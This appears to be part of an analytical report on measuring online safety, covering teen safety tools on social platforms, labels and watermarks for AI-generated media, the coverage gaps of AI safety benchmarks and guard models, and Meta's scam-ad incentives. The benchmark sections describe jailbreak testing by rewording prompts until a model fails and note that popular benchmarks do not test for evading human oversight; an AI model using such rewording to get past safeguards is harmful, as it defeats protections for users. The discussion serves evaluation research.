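Every safeguard against bullying and other harmful conduct failed on all four platforms, and only one in three tools against compulsive use succeeded. The overall success rate of 41 percent does not show how concentrated the failures were in these areas. A teenager whose main risk is bullying gains little from a feature that works against something else. In the earlier audit, too, all eight of Instagram's tools against sensitive content were rated red.

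Counting how many safety features work gives a trivial feature the same weight as a vital one. Suppose a platform has ten features, one of which could prevent 40 percent of the harm and the others 1 percent each. If only the most effective feature fails, 90 percent of the features work, but together they prevent 9 percent of the harm. If only the most effective feature works, the success rate is 10 percent, but the platform prevents 40 percent of the harm.

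The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate feature. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examined 352 press releases and safety posts that these platforms' companies issued between 2019 and 2024. A company that announces each improvement as a new tool can lengthen its list of features without protecting anyone better. Instagram's rise from 17 percent green in 2025 to a 34 percent success rate in 2026 is weak evidence of progress because the second audit tested 29 of its features instead of 47 and graded them by different criteria.

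### How many teenagers use the tools

Instagram's Take a Break feature, introduced in 2021, prompts people to pause after they have scrolled for a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that year that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. But only 1.8 percent of teenagers used the feature at one point, according to an internal document shown in court in August 2026 and reported in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

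George Volichenko, who measured uptake as a data scientist at Meta, gave an even lower number. He testified that about two in 1,000 teenage users took up the features meant to limit excessive use, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. The estimates may come from different dates or count different things, since his team also looked at whether people actually took the break. Meta's lawyer replied that two in 1,000 still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, which implies at least 100 million teenage users, about 99.8 percent of whom did not take up the features.

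Meta made the feature a default in late 2024, when it introduced separate accounts for teenagers. It had earlier turned down a proposal to do so for younger teenagers because of the cost to its usage figures, according to testimony in Ortutay (2026), *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*. In 2025 the company said that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 kept the default restrictions. They need a parent's consent to remove them, so this does not mean that 97 percent like them, but it is a huge change in reach. (Fairplay listed Take a Break as discontinued in 2025, so Mosseri may have been referring to the newer reminder that appears after 60 minutes in a day.)

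People may keep scrolling even when a reminder is switched on for everyone. Mosseri testified that the pop-ups "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". When a teenage test account reached YouTube's 60-minute limit for short videos, the app offered a button to ignore the limit for the day, although YouTube says parents can set limits that children cannot bypass. Take a Break's reminders were based on the length of a session, so somebody who opened Instagram fifty times a day for a few minutes at a time might be using it compulsively without ever triggering one.

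Much less information is available about parental controls. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Meta had not disclosed what share of parents used them, and a year later Mosseri could not recall whether it ever had, according to eNCA (2026). Without that figure, it is also hard to estimate how many families newer features reach. In February 2026 Instagram announced that it would alert parents whose children repeatedly searched for terms linked to suicide or self-harm, but Fortune (2026) reported that the alerts go only to parents enrolled in Instagram's supervision programme. If, for example, one teenager in ten has an enrolled parent, even a perfect detector would alert the parents of only about one in ten of the teenagers who make such searches. The share could be lower if teenagers in distress are less likely to have an enrolled parent.

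Research published by the London School of Economics found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have shifted away from protective defaults and towards parental controls and other tools that users operate themselves. This would make it more important how many people use these tools. Instagram's latest protection for American teenagers, a feed without recommendations, is also optional (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

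### Whether parental controls reduce harm

*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 about harassment, sexual solicitation, violent images and other harms in the past four weeks. Parental controls had no statistically significant association with exposure to harm online.

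A study of this kind cannot show that the controls don't work, because parents often switch them on when their child is already in trouble, which can hide a real benefit. Suppose that, without controls, 40 percent of high-risk teenagers and 10 percent of the others would be harmed in a month, and that controls cut each risk by a third.

| | Families with controls | Families without controls |
|---|---|---|
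| High-risk teenagers | 200 | 100 |
| Other teenagers | 100 | 200 |
| Harmed if nobody had controls | 90 | 60 |
| Actually harmed | 60 | 60 |

In both groups 20 percent of teenagers are harmed, so a survey would find no association between controls and harm even though the controls protected 30 people. The bias can also make controls look more effective than they are. Parents who set up controls may also talk to their children more about what happens online, and researchers could mistake the effect of those conversations for an effect of the controls. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as income, but a short survey is unlikely to capture everything that leads a parent to intervene.

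The sample was also small. If half of the 482 teenagers had controls, and the controls reduced the share who were harassed from 30 to 20 percent, a survey of this size would miss the difference more than a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues found that 9.6 percent had seen content online that encouraged self-harm. If controls cut that share by a third, the survey would miss the effect about three times in four. So the result makes a very large benefit less likely but is compatible with a useful one.

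Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago that came up in testimony in a Los Angeles trial, found that parental supervision and controls had little impact on children's social media use, according to The American Bazaar. The finding concerns use rather than harm, and unless the researchers assigned the controls at random, it has the same weakness as the survey.

YouTube responded to the 2026 audit by saying that 84 percent of parents who had used its supervised accounts felt more confident that their child was safer. This figure leaves out parents who never used the accounts, and a parent's confidence is poor evidence of what a child sees. A company could get better evidence by offering a safety control to randomly chosen families and later asking teenagers in families that did and didn't get the offer about their experiences. Instagram made this kind of comparison in 2021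 with its holdout group.

### Where labels on AI-generated media disappear

For a label to appear on an AI-generated picture or video, the company whose tool made it has to mark the file, the mark has to survive until somebody posts the file, and the platform has to read the mark and show the label.

In 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-made images or videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube to test whether the platforms would label them. The platforms labelled only 169, or 33 percent. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55 percent. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

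In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent, and was the only platform that had not improved.

Much of the loss starts with the image generators, because companies mark their output in different ways. OpenAI and Google attach a record in C2PA, a format named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Meta AI instead fills in the Digital Source Type field in the picture's ordinary metadata, the descriptive data stored in the file. IPTC, which defines this field, compared the formats with what the platforms seem to read.

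| Made with | How the file is marked | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA, simpler version | Labelled | Labelled | Apparently does not read C2PA |
| Google | C2PA, more complex version | Labelled | Missed | Apparently does not read C2PA |
| Meta AI | Digital Source Type field | Missed | Labelled | Labelled some |

This probably explains why the two best platforms both scored 67 percent, each recognising two of the three generators. Their software read certain formats reliably and ignored another, rather than missing pictures at random, so the remedy is to read more formats. IPTC also recommends that generators write both kinds of mark.

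A mark can also disappear before the platform reads it. Indicator found that the device used to upload a file affected whether the file got a label. Metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot, for example, makes a new file without the original's metadata. Even if a mark survives, the platform may not show a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the work on C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

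The 67 percent also overstates how much AI-generated media the best platforms label, because the test used only three well-known generators. If those three produced 60 percent of the AI images on LinkedIn and the rest carried no mark, LinkedIn would label about 40 percent of the total. The share would probably be lower for deceptive images, since people who want to fool others can choose a tool that leaves no mark. Partial labelling could make unlabelled fakes more convincing if users came to assume that a picture without a label is real.

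### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark avoids some of these losses because the generator hides the signal in the image itself. Google's SynthID is more durable than metadata, which has to be preserved along with the file, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*. But a detector can find a watermark only if the generator added one, and it may not recognise every generator's watermark. Other companies have begun to use SynthID, yet Google's Gemini chatbot can identify only content from Google's own tools, Lead Stories (2026) reports. People have to use OpenAI's separate website to check a picture from ChatGPT.

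Finding a watermark is strong evidence that AI made or altered a picture, but failing to find one may be very weak evidence that it did not. Suppose half of the pictures a fact-checker receives are AI-generated, and the detector recognises 99 percent of those from participating generators and never raises a false alarm. If 60 percent of the AI pictures come from such generators, a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 50 to 29 percent. If deceivers avoid these generators and only 5 percent come from them, a negative result lowers the chance only to 49 percent, even though the detector is just as accurate on the pictures it covers.

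Many companies have not reached even that standard. European rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, and several large companies introduced detectors around that time, according to EBU Spotlight (2026). Ten days later, Indicator published an audit of thirteen companies, including makers of AI avatars, voices and music. It found detectors for only six, and after 243 tests, only one company's tool had identified every image from its own generator. The other seven companies appeared to have no dedicated public tool, apparently in breach of their legal obligations.

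Other detectors look for traces of editing or AI generation without needing a watermark, so their scope is much wider. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, had professional investigators test six of them on authentic, altered and AI-generated images. The forensic tools caught most of the fakes but wrongly flagged many authentic images, while the AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes. The human evaluators did better than all six tools, but no platform could have an investigator examine every upload.

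## What AI safety benchmarks test and what they leave out

A language model's score on a safety benchmark depends on which prompts the testers choose, just as a deepfake detector's score depends on which pictures they choose. Developers usually use benchmark results to show that a model is safe, but a model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a benchmark and still cause harm that the benchmark leaves out.

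### How a safety benchmark works

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that researchers share to compare models. Regulators also use benchmarks under the EU's AI Act to help determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which places extra duties on their providers.

To make a typical safety benchmark, researchers write or collect several hundred requests that a model should refuse, such as a request for a keylogger, which secretly records what somebody types. They send each request to the model. A judge, often another language model with written criteria, decides whether each reply is a refusal or contains harmful material. The score is the share of requests the model refused, or the share that produced a harmful reply.

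*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes two standard collections, one with 520 prompts and Do-Not-Answer with 939. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) calls such tests "refusal benchmarks" because refusing is the only safe response to each question. It uses SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk. Other benchmarks test for biased or false answers, and XSTest tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

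A benchmark's refusal score depends on its mix of requests as well as on the model. *A Validated Prompt Bank* points out that collections often mix requests to write a keylogger with requests to explain how one works. A model that refuses every request for code and answers every request for an explanation would score 50 percent if half of the prompts ask for code, and 90 percent if nine in ten do.

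Test theorists call the thing that a test is meant to measure a construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test samples too little of it. A driving test that consisted only of parking would have this fault, even if every examiner gave the same marks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, which can reproduce a score perfectly while covering too little of what they claim to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and found patterns in the choice of subjects, tasks and metrics that weaken the claims people base on the scores. (Safety scores can also track a model's general ability, as Eriksson and colleagues note, but that is a different fault.)

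An underrepresentative benchmark has what this report calls a low scope share. Such a benchmark is especially misleading when the safeguard has the same gap, as when a company trains a filter on ten risks and then tests it on the same ten.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" together with terms such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", and read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. Two of them tested the coding scheme on ten items and discussed their disagreements. The team then divided up the benchmarks and coded them in batches, with a second member checking each one. New batches stopped revealing new patterns at about 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

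| Feature of the benchmark | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known risks with preset triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tests isolated, single exchanges | 143 | 68% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A preset trigger might be a fixed list of jailbreaks, or a sentence in which the researchers change only the person's ethnic group. Of the other 40 benchmarks, 33 look for new examples of a failure that researchers already expect, for instance by automatically rewording a prompt until one version causes the failure. Five test for problems that other branches of machine learning have documented but safety testing tends to overlook, such as models performing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two search for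 failures that nobody had predicted.

Yu and colleagues say their exact counts indicate trends and are not precise measurements. They stopped collecting benchmarks when they found no new patterns, so their 210 benchmarks are not a random sample. The counts also weight a benchmark that every large developer runs the same as one that nobody uses.

Known risks may well cause most of the harm that AI does today, so it makes sense to test for them first. The 81 percent figure therefore does not mean that benchmarks miss 81 percent of the harm. The figure for single exchanges is more worrying, because a test of one exchange cannot detect a dependency that develops over months.

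Pass-or-fail rates give an insult the same weight as instructions for poisoning someone. Only 36 of the benchmarks grade severity, and 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or company policies.

### Weighting by how common a request is

A refusal rate averaged over categories treats every category as equally common. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests the model does not refuse by the share of real requests that fall into the category:

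calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark built on the risks named in regulations and company policies. The prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with chatbots. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about current models.

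| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 1,150 |

The last two rows of the paper's main table are wrong. The table gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a calibrated frequency of 0.0115, and sexual content a refusal rate of 0.848 and a frequency of 0.0012. Those refusal rates would produce frequencies of about 0.0015 and 0.009, respectively. The appendix swaps the two refusal rates, and its results fit the formula. With either set of refusal rates, the model lets through far more sexual requests than violent ones, the opposite of what the main table shows.

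The model's refusal rate averages 89.6 percent across the four categories, but falls to 81.5 percent when each category is weighted by its prevalence. Nine in ten of the requests it does not refuse are sexual.

Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category, but adding up the categories can reverse the order. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1 percent of requests across the four categories and the smaller of two Llama 3 models refuses 82.9 percent, so Opus looks safer. But Opus refuses a smaller share of sexual requests, which are the most common kind, so it lets through about 2,000 requests per 100,000, compared with about 1,370 for Llama.

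The formula also assumes that benchmark prompts resemble real requests. If most sexual requests in WildChat are for ordinary erotic fiction and the benchmark prompts are for something worse, the model's refusal rate on real requests could be quite different from its rate on the benchmark. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has its own sampling bias and present the results as rough magnitudes.

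### Why a rate of harmful replies is not a rate of harm

Even a perfectly calibrated frequency measures replies rather than harm, and a model may answer a question without doing any harm. A model that answers a question about self-harm with sympathy and a crisis line number has not refused, and it may have given the best possible answer. Someone who gets dangerous instructions may never use them, or could have found them elsewhere. A refusal may also prevent no harm if the user gets the same answer from another model.

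Yu and colleagues use a copyright example to show how many steps separate an infringing reply from a financial loss. They imagine a platform whose 1,000 daily users each send ten queries a day, or 3.65 million queries a year in total. They assume 1 percent of these, or 36,500, are jailbreak attempts. GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6 percent of the copyright prompts in HarmBench, another benchmark, so about 219 attempts a year would succeed. The United States has roughly one copyright lawsuit for every 500 takedown notices, and at that rate the 219 infringing replies would lead to 0.44 lawsuits a year. With a typical award of $31,591, the platform can expect to lose about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

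Only the 0.6 percent comes from the benchmark, and some of the other figures are weak. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so the calculation assumes they all do. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, and a few huge awards would make the ordinary average, and therefore the expected loss, considerably higher. But the structure of the calculation is useful because it shows which figures are needed to get from a benchmark score to a loss.

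The number of users matters just as much, because two models with the same failure rate can do very different amounts of harm if one is used far more. Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers that combines the quality of replies with estimates of severity and use. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for the GPT model, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of these users at 59 percent and Claude's at 3 percent. These estimates are illustrative, and the language model that graded the replies matched an expert's judgement on only 77 percent of 30 sampled items.

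### Comparing benchmarks with regulators' lists of risks

Comparing benchmarks with an independent list of risks can reveal gaps in their coverage. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) mapped three leading safety benchmarks onto 45 categories of risk from regulations and company policies. For 21 of the categories, at most one of the three had any questions. One gap was automated decision-making, a risk that regulators in the EU, the United States and China all recognise.

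*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, between six benchmarks and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do) that developers should consider when they assess systemic risk. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of the benchmarks' 194,955 questions with the capabilities and propensities that the question tests. To check the labels, experts classified 597 of the questions by hand. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

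| Item in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
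| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues' conclusion that developers are "flying blind" on dangerous capabilities goes further than their evidence. Four of the six benchmarks are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they don't test whether a model can evade oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic had also used a specialised biology benchmark, SecureBio, which appears in the paper's survey of developers but not among the six. The zeros show that good results on popular general benchmarks are no evidence about these risks, but developers may still test for them in other ways.

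The small counts are uncertain too. If only 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a random sample of 597 would usually contain none, so the experts' check provides little evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. The large counts depend on broad definitions. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, a general knowledge test, because the researchers count a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

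The results depend even more on definitions when Prandi and colleagues group the questions into four broad risks. They report that 88.2 percent of the questions cover harmful manipulation, compared with 0.4 percent for loss of control. But they count hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation, and those two account for nearly all of the 88.2 percent. Questions on the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive make up only 0.3 percent.

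*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) covers the same four risks but uses benchmarks chosen to fit them. The researchers found 19 public benchmarks with usable evidence, including some for loss of control. This supports the view that the zeros in *Bench-2-CoP* are partly due to which tests its researchers examined. They drew 1,188 items from the 19 benchmarks, presented each item to 18 models in four altered versions and one simulated work setting, and displayed the scores on a public dashboard.

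When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst result on each item, instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop would occur even if every condition were equally hard. For example, a model that responded safely 90 percent of the time in each of the five conditions, independently, would respond safely in all five only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), a drop of 31 points. The worst case is still relevant to misuse, since an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works.

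None of these mappings measures coverage of harm. A list of risks gives one line each to a danger that has hurt a million people and a danger that has hurt nobody. The number of questions also doesn't show how good they are, since thirty-one well-designed tasks could reveal more about a model's hacking ability than ten thousand multiple-choice questions.

### Comparing benchmarks with recorded incidents

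Kong notes that researchers often derive their risk categories from regulation or theory, which may not match how deployed systems fail. Records of actual incidents offer another standard. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list for their own models with 967 risks from published frameworks and with the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. One could check a benchmark similarly by sorting its questions and the incidents into the same categories. If a category had a third of the incidents but only 1 percent of the questions, the benchmark would probably need more questions there.

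An absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that benchmark questions are unnecessary. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD's monitor has a separate class for hazards that could plausibly lead to harm, so the two give different totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) concludes that people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. Slowly developing harms are especially likely to be missing, as they are from the collection of 1,331 incidents involving children. Jiao and colleagues add that every account in that collection comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never from the child. Some incidents have causes that no set of prompts would reveal, such as the unchecked alarm that brought armed police to the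 school near Baltimore.

### How guard models perform on unfamiliar harms

Filters for AI conversations, such as Llama Guard, are also called guard models. Researchers can test directly how well a guard model performs on harms outside its training. They usually report the F1 score, which combines precision P and the detection rate D as 2PD ÷ (P + D), here on a scale from 0 to 100.

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards against more than 400 categories of risk. They collected over 1,000 rules from official policies in eight fields, including social media, finance and education. AI models then wrote messages that broke each rule, along with harmless messages on the same topics. On the social media rules, the guards had an average precision of 70 percent and caught 48 percent of the harmful messages. On Instagram's rules, their average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech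 but 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity.

Llama Guard 4 had F1 scores between 62 and 66 on social media and about 5 on rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, where it caught 3.8 percent of the violations. Meta presumably didn't build it to enforce that law, so the low score reflects the guard's scope rather than a malfunction. The higher scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the messages are harmful and a guard that flagged every message would score 67.

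Widening the scope of a safety classifier can make it worse at detecting some harms. Llama Guard's average F1 across 23 kinds of risk on Instagram rose from 29 in its first version to 61 in its fourth, and its score for misinformation rose from 5 to 69. But its score for hate speech fell from 78 in the third version to 73 in the fourth.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a guard that the Chinese security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, they collected harmful traffic that the guard let through, including three types of content missing from its training. They then wrote new training data for each type and retrained the guard. The table compares F1 scores for the original and final versions. The first row shows scores on Aegis, a public safety benchmark.

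| Test | Original guard | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86 | 88 |
| False claims about territorial sovereignty | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 98 |

A customer would have learned almost nothing about these changes from the Aegis score. It rose by two points while the guard went from missing much of the new content to catching nearly all of it. The original guard had caught 43 percent of the harmful messages about gambling, for instance.

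The original scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately looked for threats that had got past this guard. Several of the researchers work for the company that sells it. But other developers' guards also did badly on the same tests. The largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 21, 55 and 63 on the three types of content. Its score on territorial claims may reflect a disagreement about what counts as harmful, because a developer in another country might see no reason to block the same statements.

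General models may apply unfamiliar rules better than specialised guards. *SafeVision* (2025) tested image guards on eight categories outside its own training data, such as guns, gambling and cults, and gave each model a written policy and four examples. Two specialised guards did clearly worse than two general models. A guard that has learned a fixed list of harms may have trouble following a new policy even when given its text.

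More training data or a larger model won't always help, because some categories are hard to distinguish from similar content. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that every classifier it tested recognised only about 14 percent of "harmful advice". An 8-billion-parameter model did as badly as one with 4 million parameters. Harmful advice often looks like ordinary advice, so the models mostly labelled it safe. They sometimes labelled it as an illicit act instead, which a filter would still block, so less than 86 percent gets through. The paper suggests treating advice as a way of delivering other harms instead of as a separate category.

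### The case for narrow benchmarks

A narrow benchmark can be very useful for a narrow purpose. A developer who runs the same 520 prompts before and after changing a model learns whether the change has weakened its refusals, even if the prompts cover few of the possible harms. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly argues that a test that responds to a meaningful change can be valuable even when its score is a poor measure of overall safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, acknowledges that opponents of safety evaluation could use its criticisms, and says it aims to improve the tests.

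Matching benchmarks more closely to present use would also create a gap, because they would contain few prompts from the rarer categories. A sample of 1,000 prompts in the proportions of the WildChat table would include about 858 sexual prompts, 114 violent, 20 hateful and 7 about self-harm. A model that failed on 2.2 percent of self-harm prompts would pass all seven about 86 percent of the time. A better method is to test a few hundred prompts in every category and then weight the results by prevalence, which Yu and colleagues offer as an alternative to proportional sampling.

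Records of real use leave out some harms. Requests for help with a pandemic pathogen are so rare that an ordinary sample of conversations would probably contain none, and no record of present use can include harms that only a more capable model could cause. Logs also underrepresent requests that a model always refuses, because people stop making them. Sangfor's system looks for new harms by grouping conversations that differ from its training data, but it alerts staff only when a group reaches 30. It could find a wave of gambling requests and still miss five requests for something far worse. For rare and severe harms, test designers have to work from what could go wrong and weight each failure by its severity.

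It is reasonable to expect a benchmark's makers to say what it leaves out, though not to cover everything in one benchmark. Yu and colleagues recommend naming the excluded risks and conditions, such as languages other than English or conversations longer than one exchange. The makers of about a third of the benchmarks in their review name the risks they exclude.

Readers may not take in such a statement even when it is there. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard, which links each score to the benchmarks behind it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, and 15 said they could find the sources, methods and limitations, but only 10 said they understood what the score did not represent.

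## How commercial incentives shape a safeguard's scope

A benchmark may omit a risk because its makers overlooked it or had no good way to test for it. A company that sells advertising or access to an AI model may also leave a gap in a safeguard because closing it would cost money.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that commercial incentives keep safeguards narrow has four premises:

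- Widening a safeguard's scope costs the company revenue or users.
- The company that pays this cost also decides the scope.
- Other people suffer most of the harm that the safeguard leaves out.
- Outsiders can check whether a safeguard meets its specification more easily than they can see how much of the harm it covers.

If all of these premises are true, companies will tend to choose a narrower scope than the harm warrants. The argument depends on the premise about who suffers, though it is easy to leave unstated. Suppose a wider scope would cost a company C and prevent harm worth H, and the company bears a share s of that harm through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The wider scope is worth having if H > C, but the company profits from it only if sH > C. A company that bears a tenth of the harm will therefore reject any wider scope that prevents harm worth between one and ten times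 its cost. If it bore all of the harm, self-interest would lead it to choose correctly. Visibility matters because customers and regulators can punish a company only for harm they know about.

The best evidence on these premises concerns scam adverts at Meta. In November and December 2025, Reuters published several stories based on internal documents from the company's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. The stories won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints them.

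Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 percent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Its staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said early that year that real scams "might" have brought in 3 to 4 percent of revenue, which would be $5 billion to $7 billion.

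### Scams that broke only the spirit of the rules

In autumn 2024, Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23 percent, about 34, broke the company's rules. Software that enforced those rules perfectly would therefore have missed the other 77 percent, which violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included promotions for fake concert tickets, offers of 80 percent off a designer brand, and job adverts from entities posing as major technology companies.

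The police did not draw a random sample, and the share of all scam adverts that break the rules could be much higher than 23 percent. Adverts that break the rules are the ones Meta is most likely to remove before anybody reports them. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 scam adverts broke the rules and Meta had already removed 480 of those. The police would then find 120 adverts that broke the rules and 400 that didn't, so only 23 percent of the adverts they saw would break the rules, compared with 60 percent of all scam adverts. Even then, the rules would not cover two in five scam adverts.

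Reuters printed no reply from Meta about the Singapore sample, but it did get one about a similar case. In April 2025, staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency adverts from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta had removed the adverts for other reasons.

The sample also weakens one of Meta's answers to the 10 percent estimate. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* quotes David Agranovich, who directs the company's work against organised threats, objecting that the estimate included adverts that "didn't actually violate our scam policies". Most of the scams on the police's list didn't violate those policies either. Amin gave a better explanation when she said that the estimate included legitimate businesses whose adverts scammers had copied.

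### What a 95 percent threshold implies

Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95 percent certain that the advertiser is committing fraud, Reuters reported. Suppose first that the company can only ban an advertiser or do nothing. Let p be the probability of fraud, B the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and M the cost of missing a fraudulent one. A ban has an expected cost of (1 − p)B and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM, so a ban is the better choice when:

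p ÷ (1 − p) > B ÷ M

A company that starts banning at a 95 percent probability of fraud treats a false ban as 19 times as bad as a missed fraud (0.95 ÷ 0.05). With a threshold of 80 percent the ratio would be 4, and with 50 percent the two mistakes would count equally.

To illustrate the ratio, suppose 1,000 advertisers each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would stop about 900 fraudulent advertisers and wrongly punish about 100 honest businesses, but the threshold doesn't allow it.

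A high ratio has some justification, since a small shop may get most of its customers through Instagram and some fraudulent advertisers never find a victim. But if a wrongly banned shop loses $1,900 before it wins its appeal, a ratio of 19 implies that a missed fraudster does $100 of harm, which seems far too low for people who steal life savings. The calculation also assumes that Meta's scores are accurate. If only 80 percent of advertisers with a score of 95 were really fraudsters, the implied ratio would be 4.

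Meta has another option, however. Since 2024 it has charged likely scammers who fall below the threshold more to win the auctions in which advertisers compete for space. Staff called these higher prices "penalty bids". Let r be the share of a fraudster's harm that the higher price prevents, and let h be its cost to an honest advertiser as a share of the cost of a ban. A company that switches from penalty to ban at 95 percent is then acting as if:

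B ÷ M = 19 × (1 − r) ÷ (1 − h)

If the higher price prevents half the harm and costs honest advertisers a tenth as much as a ban would, the ratio falls to about 11. If it prevents a tenth of the harm and costs them half as much as a ban would, the ratio rises to 34. So we can't tell from the threshold alone how Meta weighs the two mistakes.

The penalty also brings in money, which gives Meta, but not the victims, a reason to prefer it to a ban. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, paid higher prices after Meta found that more than half of the firm's adverts broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta said it later cut ties with the firm. Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. Even if the penalty did lower revenue, banning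 the same advertisers would presumably have cost Meta more.

### What a wider scope costs

Meta's own calculations strongly support the premise that safety costs the company revenue. Reuters reported that in the first half of 2025, the team that vets questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The team's manager told it to be cautious and referred to "specific revenue guardrails". Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

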